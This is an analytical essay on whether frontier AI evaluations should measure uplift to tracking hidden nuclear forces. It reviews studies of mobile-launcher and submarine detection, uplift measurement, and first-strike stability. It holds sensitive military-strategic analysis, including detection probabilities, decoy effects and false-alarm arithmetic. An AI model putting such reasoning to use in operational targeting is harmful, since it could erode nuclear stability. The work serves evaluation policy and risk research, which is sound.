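# Should Frontier Model Evaluations Test Uplift to Strategic Target-Tracking?

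## Background on survivable nuclear forces and capability testing

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if the state could still fire nuclear weapons after being attacked, so several states hide part of their arsenals in submarines that can stay submerged for months or on trucks that drive between concealed sites. General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, have become good at sifting large volumes of text, images and data. The questions are whether these models could help a state find those hidden weapons, and whether governments or the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models should test for that ability.

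*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper opposing a race to build human-level AI, treats nuclear instability as an underrepresented catastrophic risk and lists AI-based intelligence on the positions of missiles and submarines as one possible cause. The worry has since become more concrete. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). On 23 November 2026, The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the review, reporting that Chinese military researchers fear AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Such studies are weak evidence of what the technology can do,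 though better evidence of what worries Beijing. A government that thinks its missiles are exposed may act on that belief whether or not it is right.

Recent wars have added to this concern. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites Israel's Operation Rising Lion, which reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. However, Iran's missiles carried no nuclear warheads, and neither campaign had to find every target at once. AI developers have also begun to examine military targeting. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) describes tests of how well models locate people and write software for drones. The company also disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to target US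 naval forces with Claude's help, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026).

### How nuclear forces survive

A second strike is nuclear retaliation after absorbing an attack. A survivable force is large and well protected enough that what remains after an enemy's first strike can still retaliate. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, described three ways to take away a rival's second strike: destroying the whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival had left. Strategic target-tracking means finding survivable forces and keeping track of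 their positions for long enough to attack them. It matters mostly for the splendid first strike.

Some forces survive through hardening. Their missiles sit in reinforced underground silos, protected by the number of warheads an attacker would need to destroy them. *America's Strategic Deterrent*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants to keep the US silos, describes the missiles in them as highly survivable against all but multiple strikes from high-yield warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, warn that one missile carrying several independently aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos, so leaders in a crisis may feel pressure to launch before they lose their own missiles. On either view, a better search tool changes little because the attacker generally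 already knows where the silos are.

Concealed forces survive because the enemy does not know where they are. A submarine or a mobile launcher (a vehicle that carries and fires a missile) is vulnerable once found. Hardening tends to fail gradually as attacking missiles become more accurate, and the defender can watch that happen in flight tests. Concealment, however, could fail abruptly if the adversary changed its search methods without the defender seeing it. Even the suspicion that concealment had failed could do damage. The US lieutenant general Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI-enhanced systems that reliably locate submerged missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

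### Which states rely on which forces

The five states that have had nuclear weapons longest have made quite different choices. The submarine counts below come from Kristensen and Korda's survey of forces as of January 2026.

| State | Missile submarines | Land-based missiles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 400, all in silos |
| Russia | 8 of the Borei class, plus some older boats | Silos and mobile launchers |
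| China | 6 | Silos and mobile launchers |
| United Kingdom | 4, with at least one always on patrol | None |
| France | In service, with a new class due in the mid-2030s | None |

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers, notes that China and Russia field mobile launchers, while the United States, Britain and France do not. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributed the American choice to politics, saying that people would not accept nuclear missiles being driven around near their cities.

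Britain depends entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent. The United States keeps a little over half of its deployed warheads on them, about 970 of 1,770. According to Kristensen and Korda's figures, a US submarine can carry 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, so one that escaped an attack could still fire about 80 to 100 warheads.

China is the case where finding the weapons matters on land as well as at sea. It has about 620 warheads and stores most of them separately from its missiles. Stanciuc reports that it has also built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and the US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that more than 100 of them held missiles. An attacker who cannot tell which silos hold missiles has to strike them all, so concealment helps protect even this hardened force.

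The other four nuclear-armed states rely less on sea-based weapons. India may have started occasional patrols with one submarine carrying about 12 warheads. Pakistan is still developing and testing its sea-based weapons, and relies mainly on land-based missiles and aircraft. North Korea has concentrated on land-based missiles, and Israel discloses almost nothing about its nuclear forces.

### From a detection to a strike

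Claims that AI will "find" a nuclear force often run together four steps, and evidence about one of them says little about the rest.

When a satellite image shows a long vehicle at the edge of a wood, noticing that something is there is detection. Working out whether it is a missile launcher, a decoy or a timber lorry is identification, which states build decoys to make hard. Tracking means still knowing where the vehicle is an hour later, after the satellite has passed over and cloud has come in. The last step is to act before that information is out of date.

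The area in which a mobile launcher could be found grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. A land-based missile takes just under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Suppose the launcher can drive in any direction at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacker needs 15 minutes to decide. When the missile lands, 45 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science, quoted by Stanciuc, wrote that AI could cut US decision-making time from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. In this example, that would roughly halve the area, to about 1,400 square kilometres, without any improvement in sensors. Real launchers keep mostly to roads, so the actual areas would be smaller, but the same relation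 holds.

The steps also multiply. If an attacker has to succeed at all four for every one of *n* launchers, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of getting them all is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)ⁿ

where *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of success at each step. With 99% at every step and 50 launchers, that comes to about 13%. Independence is a generous simplification in both directions. A decoy that fools the attacker once will probably fool it again, and a real breakthrough would raise the odds against every launcher together.

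Anthropic cites one military version of these stages, the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Find" means picking out a target and learning enough to know what it is and why it matters. "Fix" means establishing where it is at a particular time. Anthropic's tests of locating people cover only those two stages. The company acknowledges that these tests do not closely emulate locating something in near-real time on a thinly populated battlefield, which is closer to the problem of finding a mobile launcher. Its drone tests reach the later stages. In one of them, models wrote software to follow a vehicle on a road and fly a simulated drone into it, but the vehicle started a few hundred metres away and already marked in the camera's view, so the test did not require searching for it.

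Three techniques come up repeatedly in discussions of this kind of search:

- **Sensor fusion** combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of what is where. A phone does this when its map follows a car through a tunnel: the satellite signal drops out, and the motion sensors carry the estimate forward.
- **Pattern-of-life analysis** infers the routines of people or units from repeated observations. Somebody who works at home does it on learning that the post comes around eleven, except on Mondays.
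- **Geolocation** works out where a photo, text or signal comes from, as anyone does who recognises the seaside town in a friend's holiday picture.

Open-source intelligence is intelligence produced only from public or commercially sold information. The usefulness of each technique depends on the target. A geolocated photo gives one position at one past moment, which may be all an attacker needs for a building but almost useless for a truck. A known routine can help predict where the truck will be while nobody is watching it, as long as its crew keeps to that routine.

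### Capability scores and uplift

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers often run such tests before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, reports evaluations on chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the risk that the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, but not on strategic target-tracking.

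In most evaluations, testers give the model tasks with known answers and score its capability by how well it does. Uplift, by contrast, is how much better, faster or more cheaply an actor does a task with the model than with the best tools otherwise available. Measuring it requires a comparison, ideally between two similar groups of people attempting the same task, both with every other tool but only one with the model.

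One of Anthropic's results could easily be mistaken for evidence of uplift, which Anthropic says it did not measure directly. In a test on simulated social-media posts, the typical sample ran to about 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview delivered its complete assessment in about 11 minutes. But no analysts did the task with and without the model, and nobody compared the model with the software an intelligence agency already owns. The time saved would also shrink if a person then had to check the output.

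A model's test score can overstate or understate the uplift it gives. A model may score very well and give no uplift to a navy whose purpose-built detector already does the job better. It may also score badly on its own but greatly help someone who can catch its mistakes. Anthropic therefore treats its results on drone software, where models worked without human partners, as a lower bound.

For nuclear forces, testers must also decide whose uplift to measure. Hardly anyone except a nuclear-armed state could use a missile submarine's position to disarm its owner, so the relevant baseline is usually that state's best classified system, which an AI company cannot see. A test with student volunteers might find enormous uplift but provide no evidence about deterrence. Testers would most want to detect destabilizing uplift, which gives a state reason to strike first or to fear that its own forces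 can be found.

### Help with analysis and help with research

A general model could help a state track strategic targets by speeding up analysts' work on data the state already holds, or by helping researchers invent better sensors and algorithms.

The case for analysis rests on a backlog of unexamined intelligence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. Anthropic similarly argues that, in targeting generally, much of the protection for people, programmes and facilities comes from the cost of the labour needed to connect scattered data, more than from secrecy. If that holds for mobile launchers, cheap machine labour could erode their protection. The argument applies less well to submarines, because faster analysis cannot find a boat that no sensor registered.

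AI help with research could in principle get around that limit. In a personal blog post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to design and deploy systems that detect submarines and mobile launchers. Anthropic says more cautiously that models could be a source of geopolitical disruption if they became innovative researchers in space and undersea warfare. A new way to detect submarines would still have to work in the ocean, and Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) stresses that physics, for now, keeps the water far from transparent.

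The routes differ in how much warning they would give. Faster analysis needs no new equipment in the field, so a rival might not learn that anything had changed, whereas filling an ocean with new sensors takes years and others would notice. Winter-Levy draws this contrast between invisible and visible advances. It does not exactly match the distinction between analysis and research, because research can also produce an algorithm that runs on old data, which would be as hard to detect as faster analysis.

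Specialised software also blurs the distinction between research and analysis. Much of what people call AI in this field is a detector trained for one job, such as picking out a type of vehicle in satellite images. A general model may be worse than the detector at that job but still be able to write and improve the detector's code. In that case the model helps with research, even though the finished detector does analysis.

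The difference matters a lot for testing because analysis can be scored against an answer key, such as which town a photo came from or whether two accounts belong to the same person. No answer key exists for a detection method that hasn't been invented, so a test of research help has to rely on stand-ins, such as whether a model can reproduce a known advance or improve an algorithm on a harmless problem. Anthropic lists tests that would give early warning of such advances as future work.

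## Technical studies of how hard missile launchers and submarines are to find

A general model could do more to help find a hidden nuclear force if analysts lack the time to study the data than if sensors never collect it. Nearly all the researchers who have tried to determine which is the case have used unclassified information. This is a serious limitation, because outside experts have badly misjudged this subject before.

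### What the United States could find during the Cold War

In the 1950s the United States was already locating the Soviet Union's bomber bases, although most analysts at the RAND Corporation, then the centre of American thinking about nuclear war, believed it could not. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes a programme called Wringer, which debriefed more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Spy planes added photographs, and from 1960 satellites covered the whole Soviet Union. Andrew Marshall, one of the RAND analysts who knew how good the intelligence was, complained that his colleagues had come across as "a set of babes in the woods".

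Long and Green argue that outsiders later made the same mistake about mobile weapons. By the late 1960s, the US Navy could roughly locate a Soviet missile submarine using a network of underwater microphones. A quiet American attack submarine could then follow it, sometimes for its entire patrol. At least three times in 1970, the American submarine collided with the one it was trailing. The United States also invested heavily in tracking Soviet mobile launchers, and Long and Green consider that effort an underappreciated success.

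This historical evidence shows only what one state achieved against one opponent, with help from geography. Early Soviet submarine missiles had such short ranges that the boats had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. Long and Green also take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular date. A successful strike required more than finding the weapons, and by the later Cold War the Soviet Union could launch within minutes during a crisis. Still, the history is a good reason to distrust confident statements, including reassuring ones, that are based on open literature.

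### Studies of mobile launchers

Much of the later debate responds to Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that computing has undermined both hardening and concealment. They summarize the case in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), using geospatial analysis and unclassified models of attacks. Their most striking finding is that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. This improvement in accuracy threatens silos but has no bearing on concealment.

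Lieber and Press argue that technology is making nuclear forces harder to conceal. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can get their data to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press concede that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge and that the strongest states should be able to keep their weapons safe, but they expect weaker nuclear states to struggle. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas disputed the argument in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a published exchange with Lieber and Press.

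The Iraqi example may be a poor guide. CSIS repeats Long and Green's objection that the stakes and the available intelligence in 1991 were unlike those in a hunt for nuclear weapons, and it considers Israel's campaign against Iran's missiles a closer parallel. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, after years of preparation, including smuggling attack drones into the country. In a nuclear war, a country could still retaliate with the remaining two-thirds.

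In *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald (2021) estimated how well radar satellites could track mobile missile launchers. He ran many randomized simulations of satellite constellations to estimate how often they would detect a launcher. He then modelled how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position and how many weapons it would take to cover the area where the launcher might be. He applied the model to attacks on a peer of the United States and on a weaker state. Tracking was possible, but it required at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and it was vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or that defenders already had. MacDonald concluded that such satellites were unlikely to undermine the survivability of mobile launchers.

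His cost estimate may soon be outdated. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. An early commercial imaging satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms and cost $200 million to build, while one with much higher resolution now weighs 110 kilograms and costs less than $5 million. According to AI Frontiers, the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.

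Cheaper satellites weaken the objection that nobody would pay for such a system. They weaken the finding about countermeasures much less, because an inexpensive countermeasure that defeats the satellites would still do so if they were cheaper. A stronger objection to MacDonald's analysis is that he modelled only one kind of sensor. An attacker who combined several might overcome a countermeasure that works against radar alone, and Fetter and Sankaran expect any threat to mobile forces to come from a combination of technologies.

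Other researchers have modelled the whole attack. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to China's forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. In each case China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. CSIS adapted the model to the 2030s. Launchers that stayed in their garrisons mostly did not survive. When China had dispersed a considerably larger force on high alert, at most 22 launchers survived, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. The results show how much leaving its garrison improves a launcher's chance of survival, but they can't measure the effect of better AI on detection because they depend heavily on assumed chances of detection, which CSIS took from Wu's study. CSIS still calls disarming China a very difficult mission, partly because the United States would use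 up warheads it needs to deter Russia.

### Why an accurate detector can still fail

*AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the search for missile launchers as a problem of separating signal from noise that suits machine learning unusually well.

Suppose that a country has 100 mobile launchers among a million vehicles, and that a program examines every vehicle once. It catches 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore flags

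0.99 × 100 = 99 launchers

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 other vehicles

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged vehicles is a missile launcher. The United States would need more than five times as many warheads as it has deployed to attack every flagged vehicle.

The fault lies in the rarity of launchers, and more evidence can make up for it only by removing nearly all the false alarms while keeping nearly all the launchers. Suppose that the attacker could check each flagged vehicle again, with the same accuracy, and then a third time:

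| Checks passed | Launchers still flagged | False alarms | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1 |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 3 |

Three excellent checks almost solve the problem, but each misses one launcher. At the CSIS model's ratio of warheads to launchers, those three launchers would carry about four warheads.

The table also optimistically assumes that the checks' errors are independent. An additional check helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the other checks.

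But no intelligence agency would start from a million vehicles. If it could already narrow the search to 10,000 vehicles that included all the launchers, the first check would flag 99 launchers and only 99 other vehicles. In this example, knowing where a force lives and trains cuts false alarms as much as a second near-perfect detector would. The Cold War agencies spent decades collecting that kind of knowledge.

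The original million-vehicle search is also where analysts' labour matters most. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 840 hours to check all 10,098 flags. A team of 100 would need a little over eight hours, and a moving launcher could be hundreds of kilometres away by then. A general model that did the same work in minutes would remove the delay, but it would produce a usable target only if the available data were good enough to show which flags were launchers.

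### How the hider can respond

The defender can use decoys to increase the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose that the country in the example adds 200 decoys that pass every check as often as a real launcher does. After three checks, the attacker would have flagged 97 launchers, one ordinary vehicle and 194 decoys. Two-thirds of the flags would again be wrong, even though the attacker's software would be as accurate as before.

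Disguise has a similar effect. Defence Security Asia's *China Disguises DF-Series Nuclear ICBM Launchers as Zoomlion Construction Cranes* describes images from December 2025 that are said to show Chinese launchers in yellow housings with a crane maker's branding. Defence Security Asia is a regional defence outlet, and the claim needs better confirmation. But the logic is sound, because China has so many construction cranes that an attacker trying to detect the disguised launchers would have to accept many false alarms from real cranes.

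The defender can also attack the software that analyses the images. Jingjie He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, examines threats to AI that analyses satellite images, drawing on a decade of research into making image classifiers fail. Some experiments used printed patterns to hide objects from aerial detectors, and others tampered with a detector's training data. Most of the experiments tested narrow detectors, so they leave open how well these methods would work against a general model that can also weigh written reports.

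Defenders can also offset better tracking by building larger arsenals, as FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned. It found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on the search for mobile missiles. Fetter and Sankaran expect new technology to help the hider too, by offering new means of deception, as well as communications and warning systems that are harder to destroy. Wermeling (2026) argues in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* that such tools may prove crucial for the US Army's and Marine Corps' new conventional launchers.

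None of this guarantees that the defender will succeed. Decoys cost money, crews get careless, and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can see may prepare for the wrong threat. But armies already know how to carry out most of the defender's measures, while the attacker needs a complicated system to work against nearly every launcher at once.

### Studies of missile submarines

Submerged submarines are hidden from satellites, unlike missile launchers driving on land, but published studies disagree about whether this will continue to protect them.

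The most pessimistic of these studies for navies is *Transparent Oceans?*, from the Australian National University. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) concluded that the oceans are at least likely (75%), and from some perspectives very likely (90%), to become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that others will be able to detect submarines in them. They expected progress in stealth to lower the odds only from very likely to likely.

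Those percentages, including the 75%, are a careful record of what a varied group of scientists expected, and no demonstrated way of detecting submarines supports them. Williams (2020), in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, explains how she and her co-authors produced them. They broke the main question into a hierarchy of smaller ones, each with opposing possible answers, then collected evidence on each and judged how far to trust it. Software combined the judgements using subjective logic, a form of probability that also tracks how uncertain each judgement is. Williams calls the process inherently subjective and considers it a strength that anyone can change the inputs. In ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* (2023), the team described the model as "a series of educated guesses".

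Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, works in the opposite direction, starting from particular technologies and estimating what each could physically do. He describes the method in an earlier talk on the study, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, as a broad survey with order-of-magnitude calculations. Such estimates can show that an idea falls short by a factor of a thousand, but they are too rough to distinguish a good sensor from a slightly better one.

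Sanchez rejects all but one of the proposed ways to detect submarines. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that limit detection today. Satellites and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light, would need advances far beyond what he considers plausible in the foreseeable future. The exception is applying AI to signals from passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, but he finds even those gains "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

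Sanchez's conclusion has two limits. He judged the AI algorithms by what the unclassified literature has demonstrated, and during the Cold War that literature did not reliably show what navies could do. His reassurance also applies only to submarines that are survivable now, and some may not be. CSIS describes China's current missile submarines as two orders of magnitude noisier than their American and Russian counterparts, and doubts that they would survive. A modest improvement in sonar processing matters more against a noisy submarine that stays near a known coast than against a quiet one somewhere in the Pacific.

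In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) reaches a conclusion similar to Sanchez's by looking at how navies operate. He notes that an American missile submarine can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so an adversary would fail at the first step of the search. Russia and China keep their submarines closer to home, in waters they can defend with aircraft, ships and mines. An attacker might find a submarine there but lose the vessel or aircraft it sent to search.

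Stefanick gives two reasons to expect missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. First, there are fundamental limits on what any algorithm can extract from noisy data, especially when the other side adds decoys and jamming. A program tuned to catch fainter sounds will also raise more false alarms, the same problem that the million vehicles create on land. Second, the defender can use new sensors and underwater drones more easily than the attacker, because they are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean.

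Stefanick also points out that the ranges at which submarines can hear one another seem to be shrinking despite better sonar. In 1970, American submarines hit Soviet ones because they were following them so closely. Nuclear submarines still collide occasionally, he writes, but now because they are so hard to detect. The modelling in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggests that warming is also reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

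A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that networked drones and sensors that do not rely on sound will make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. It suggests that satellite radar might help by detecting disturbances on the sea surface, an approach that Sanchez rejects. Asia Times reports a Chinese claim that an AI-based system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. It also reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, replied that such a system would need many interconnected layers of sensors and probably extensive data on how particular submarines sound.

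The forecasts disagree partly because they cover different dates. Stefanick's 20 years end in about 2045, before the decade the Australian team had in mind, so a person could believe both. Sanchez and the Australian team are harder to reconcile. Sanchez's approach deserves more weight for the period that matters for deciding what to test today, because readers can check each of his arguments against known physics. The Australian estimate is more useful as a reminder that science can change a lot in 30 years.

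### The forecast of a disarming strike by the mid-2030s

Pimpale, who also wrote the AI Frontiers article, thinks the sceptics are underrating what cheap research could do. In that article, Pimpale argues that surveillance satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors all rely on known principles, and that states have not built enough of them because they cost too much. If AI cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, a state with a large lead in AI could afford to build them all. It could then plausibly destroy a rival's nuclear forces and intercept whatever survived.

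Pimpale supports the tenfold figure with the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales another 21% or 22%, and production the remaining 31% to 51%. Even if AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require production to become about 70% to 80% cheaper. Pimpale argues that much of the price of components also pays for intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This argument is reasonable for some components but much less persuasive for steel, fuel and technicians' wages.

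Pimpale accepts that time is also a constraint, since even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. If sea trials and other physical tests took up 40% of a programme's schedule, doing all the other work instantly would make the programme only two and a half times faster. Pimpale still estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could have the weapons within two to five years of gaining that lead.

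The forecast is most plausible for attacks that require the least tracking. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version, because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where the attacker already knows to look. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Once the launchers had dispersed in a crisis, the attacker would need to track them too. Pimpale also concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. The attacker would hope to use its better AI to defeat each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next.

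Even a peacetime attack would probably miss some weapons, so the plan depends on missile defence. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. The plan would add thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in space. A rival would see most of this construction.

The most serious disagreement with the sceptics is about submarines. Pimpale relies on radar satellites and lidar to find them and on underwater drones to follow them. Sanchez rules out the satellites and the lidar on physical grounds. If he is right, making the satellites ten times cheaper would not help an attacker find submarines. However, his judgement "implausible in the foreseeable future" is partly a prediction about the speed of engineering, which Pimpale expects AI to change. Faster research could undermine that part of Sanchez's case. It would do less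 to undermine his case against quantum sensors, which he rejects because they don't address what limits detection now.

Stefanick and Pimpale also differ on who gets the technology. Stefanick expects the United States and its allies to improve at about the same pace as Russia and China, so that defenders keep up with attackers. Pimpale assumes that either the United States or China pulls well ahead. Neither assumption comes from studying the ocean, so somebody who expects a small AI lead has little reason to fear Pimpale's forecast, even if every sensor in it works.

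As a prediction, it requires a large AI lead, a steep fall in the cost of physical production, a submarine-detection method that Sanchez considers implausible, and a missile shield larger than any yet built. Any one of these might happen by the mid-2030s. The chance that all of them happen before the rival responds must be much lower, but a rival that disagreed might act without waiting to see whether they did.

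### Which obstacles are labour

Much of the difficulty in finding mobile launchers comes from labour of a kind that general models do well. People have to go through thousands of doubtful detections, compare them with old reports, and recognise the same vehicle in different photographs.

More labour cannot make up for a missing observation, for instance when a launcher left its tunnel while no satellite was overhead. MacDonald estimates that removing this obstacle for one kind of sensor would take 50 satellites. More labour may expose a clumsy decoy, by comparing it with everything else on file, but it cannot expose a good one, which leaves no sign of the deception in the data.

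Getting access to the target is another obstacle, which commentators on AI tend to neglect. Wringer worked because hundreds of thousands of people had returned from the Soviet Union. Israel infiltrated Iran's military enterprise before it attacked. In both cases the advantage came from having people or equipment close to the target, and a model can only make better use of the information they collect.

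Physics and a lack of sensors mostly protect submarines from detection. The exception is sonar processing, which is software and the only route to better detection that Sanchez found credible. A general model could help engineers improve that software, and a navy could run the improved version on equipment it already has. The gain would go to navies with large collections of submarine recordings. An AI developer would need those recordings to measure the gain, but navies guard them closely.

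## Whether better tracking makes nuclear war more likely

Even if AI made hidden weapons much easier to find, a war would start only if a government chose to use that advantage, or acted out of fear that another would. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's test of a stable nuclear balance, which is that neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Crisis instability sets in when leaders in a confrontation stop believing this. Each side then thinks that if war is coming anyway, it would do better to fire first.

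A simple calculation shows how tracking affects this choice. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. If it strikes first, it loses *F* cities to whatever the rival fires back. If it waits and the rival attacks, it loses a larger number, *S*. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Counting only these losses, striking first is better when

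*F* < *p* × *S*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/*S*

While both sides can hide their weapons, *F* is almost as large as *S*. If the government would lose 18 cities by striking first and 20 by being struck first, it would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming before it struck. If better tracking let it destroy most of the rival's weapons, so that it would lose only two cities by striking first, it would have to be just over 10% sure. The rival's leaders can make the same calculation. Once they guess that this threshold has fallen, they have more reason to expect an attack, and their preparations for it will look threatening to the government.

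The calculation helps separate the arguments about *F* from those about *p*, though no real government decides by counting cities, and most would be unwilling to start a nuclear war even at much better odds.

### The temptation to strike first

A state that can find a rival's weapons can benefit even if it never fires at them. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 for specialists in AI and nuclear security. They argue that a weaker state may back down in a crisis merely because it fears that its rival has this capability. The threat is much more believable if the stronger state could carry it out with conventional rather than nuclear weapons. Such a crisis could end in a concession, or with the weaker state firing before it lost the chance.

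Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that any government would attempt a disarming strike. On 80,000 Hours, they argued that an attacker would need near certainty about every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at the same time. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons. The president would have to believe it enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads. Nobody could test the plan in advance, and the attacker would also have to be certain it had seen through every decoy and disguise.

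The objection about testing is strong, though it applies to some parts of the plan more than others. A navy can follow a rival's submarines for years and learn how often it loses them, as the US Navy did during the Cold War. But it cannot practise against all of them at once, or against the tricks the rival is saving for a war. Its success rate in peacetime is therefore probably higher than it would be in a war.

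How much certainty an attacker needs depends on how much retaliation it could accept, and strategists have long disagreed about that. Winter-Levy described two camps. Most academics in the field hold that if even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that destroying the other 90% would mean little. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Its supporters add that American threats are more credible, and so deter better, if a rival believes the United States could limit the damage. They could see value in a tracking system even if it missed several launchers.

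For several years after 1945, the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none, but the United States did not attack. This is some evidence that a country with a nuclear advantage won't necessarily use it to strike first. Winter-Levy attributes the restraint partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive strike. However, this is only one case, and the American arsenal was very small at the time.

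Lalwani and Winter-Levy's argument is most convincing for a surprise attack. In peacetime the alternative to attacking is peace, so a small chance of losing several cities is reason enough to hold back. Their argument is weaker in a severe crisis, when a leader who already expects a nuclear attack might prefer to strike first if that would destroy most of the rival's weapons. The danger therefore depends a great deal on what makes leaders expect an attack.

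### Fear of being found

Certainty matters much less to the state hiding its weapons. Its leaders may act if they think the other side might believe it can find all those weapons, whether or not it can. Geist and Lohn write that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works. Horowitz and colleagues likewise think automation is more likely to be seen as improving counterforce than to actually improve it.

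The RAND workshops showed how hard it would be to settle the matter by argument. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could make it possible to track and target an adversary's retaliatory forces. Another, which included a prominent expert on programs that generate convincing fakes, disagreed because the hider could fool the software. If experts at the same workshops cannot agree, a government will find it hard to be sure what a rival's secret programme can do.

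The most alarming response to such fear would be a deliberate first strike, usually described as "use them or lose them". Such a strike makes little sense for a state that cannot disarm its rival. If Russia or China attacked the United States first, American submarines would still retaliate, so *F* would stay close to *S*. Attacking would guarantee a catastrophe that might otherwise not happen. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whose work Horowitz and colleagues cite, argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen.

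A more plausible danger is that a frightened state plans to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, without waiting for the first explosions. This makes a false alarm much more dangerous. Suppose that in quiet times leaders put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in 100,000. In a crisis, believing that the enemy can find their missiles, they put it at one in 100. Their warning system always detects a real attack, but on one day in 1,000 it also gives a false alarm. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

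in quiet times: 0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

in the crisis: 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.00099) ≈ 91%
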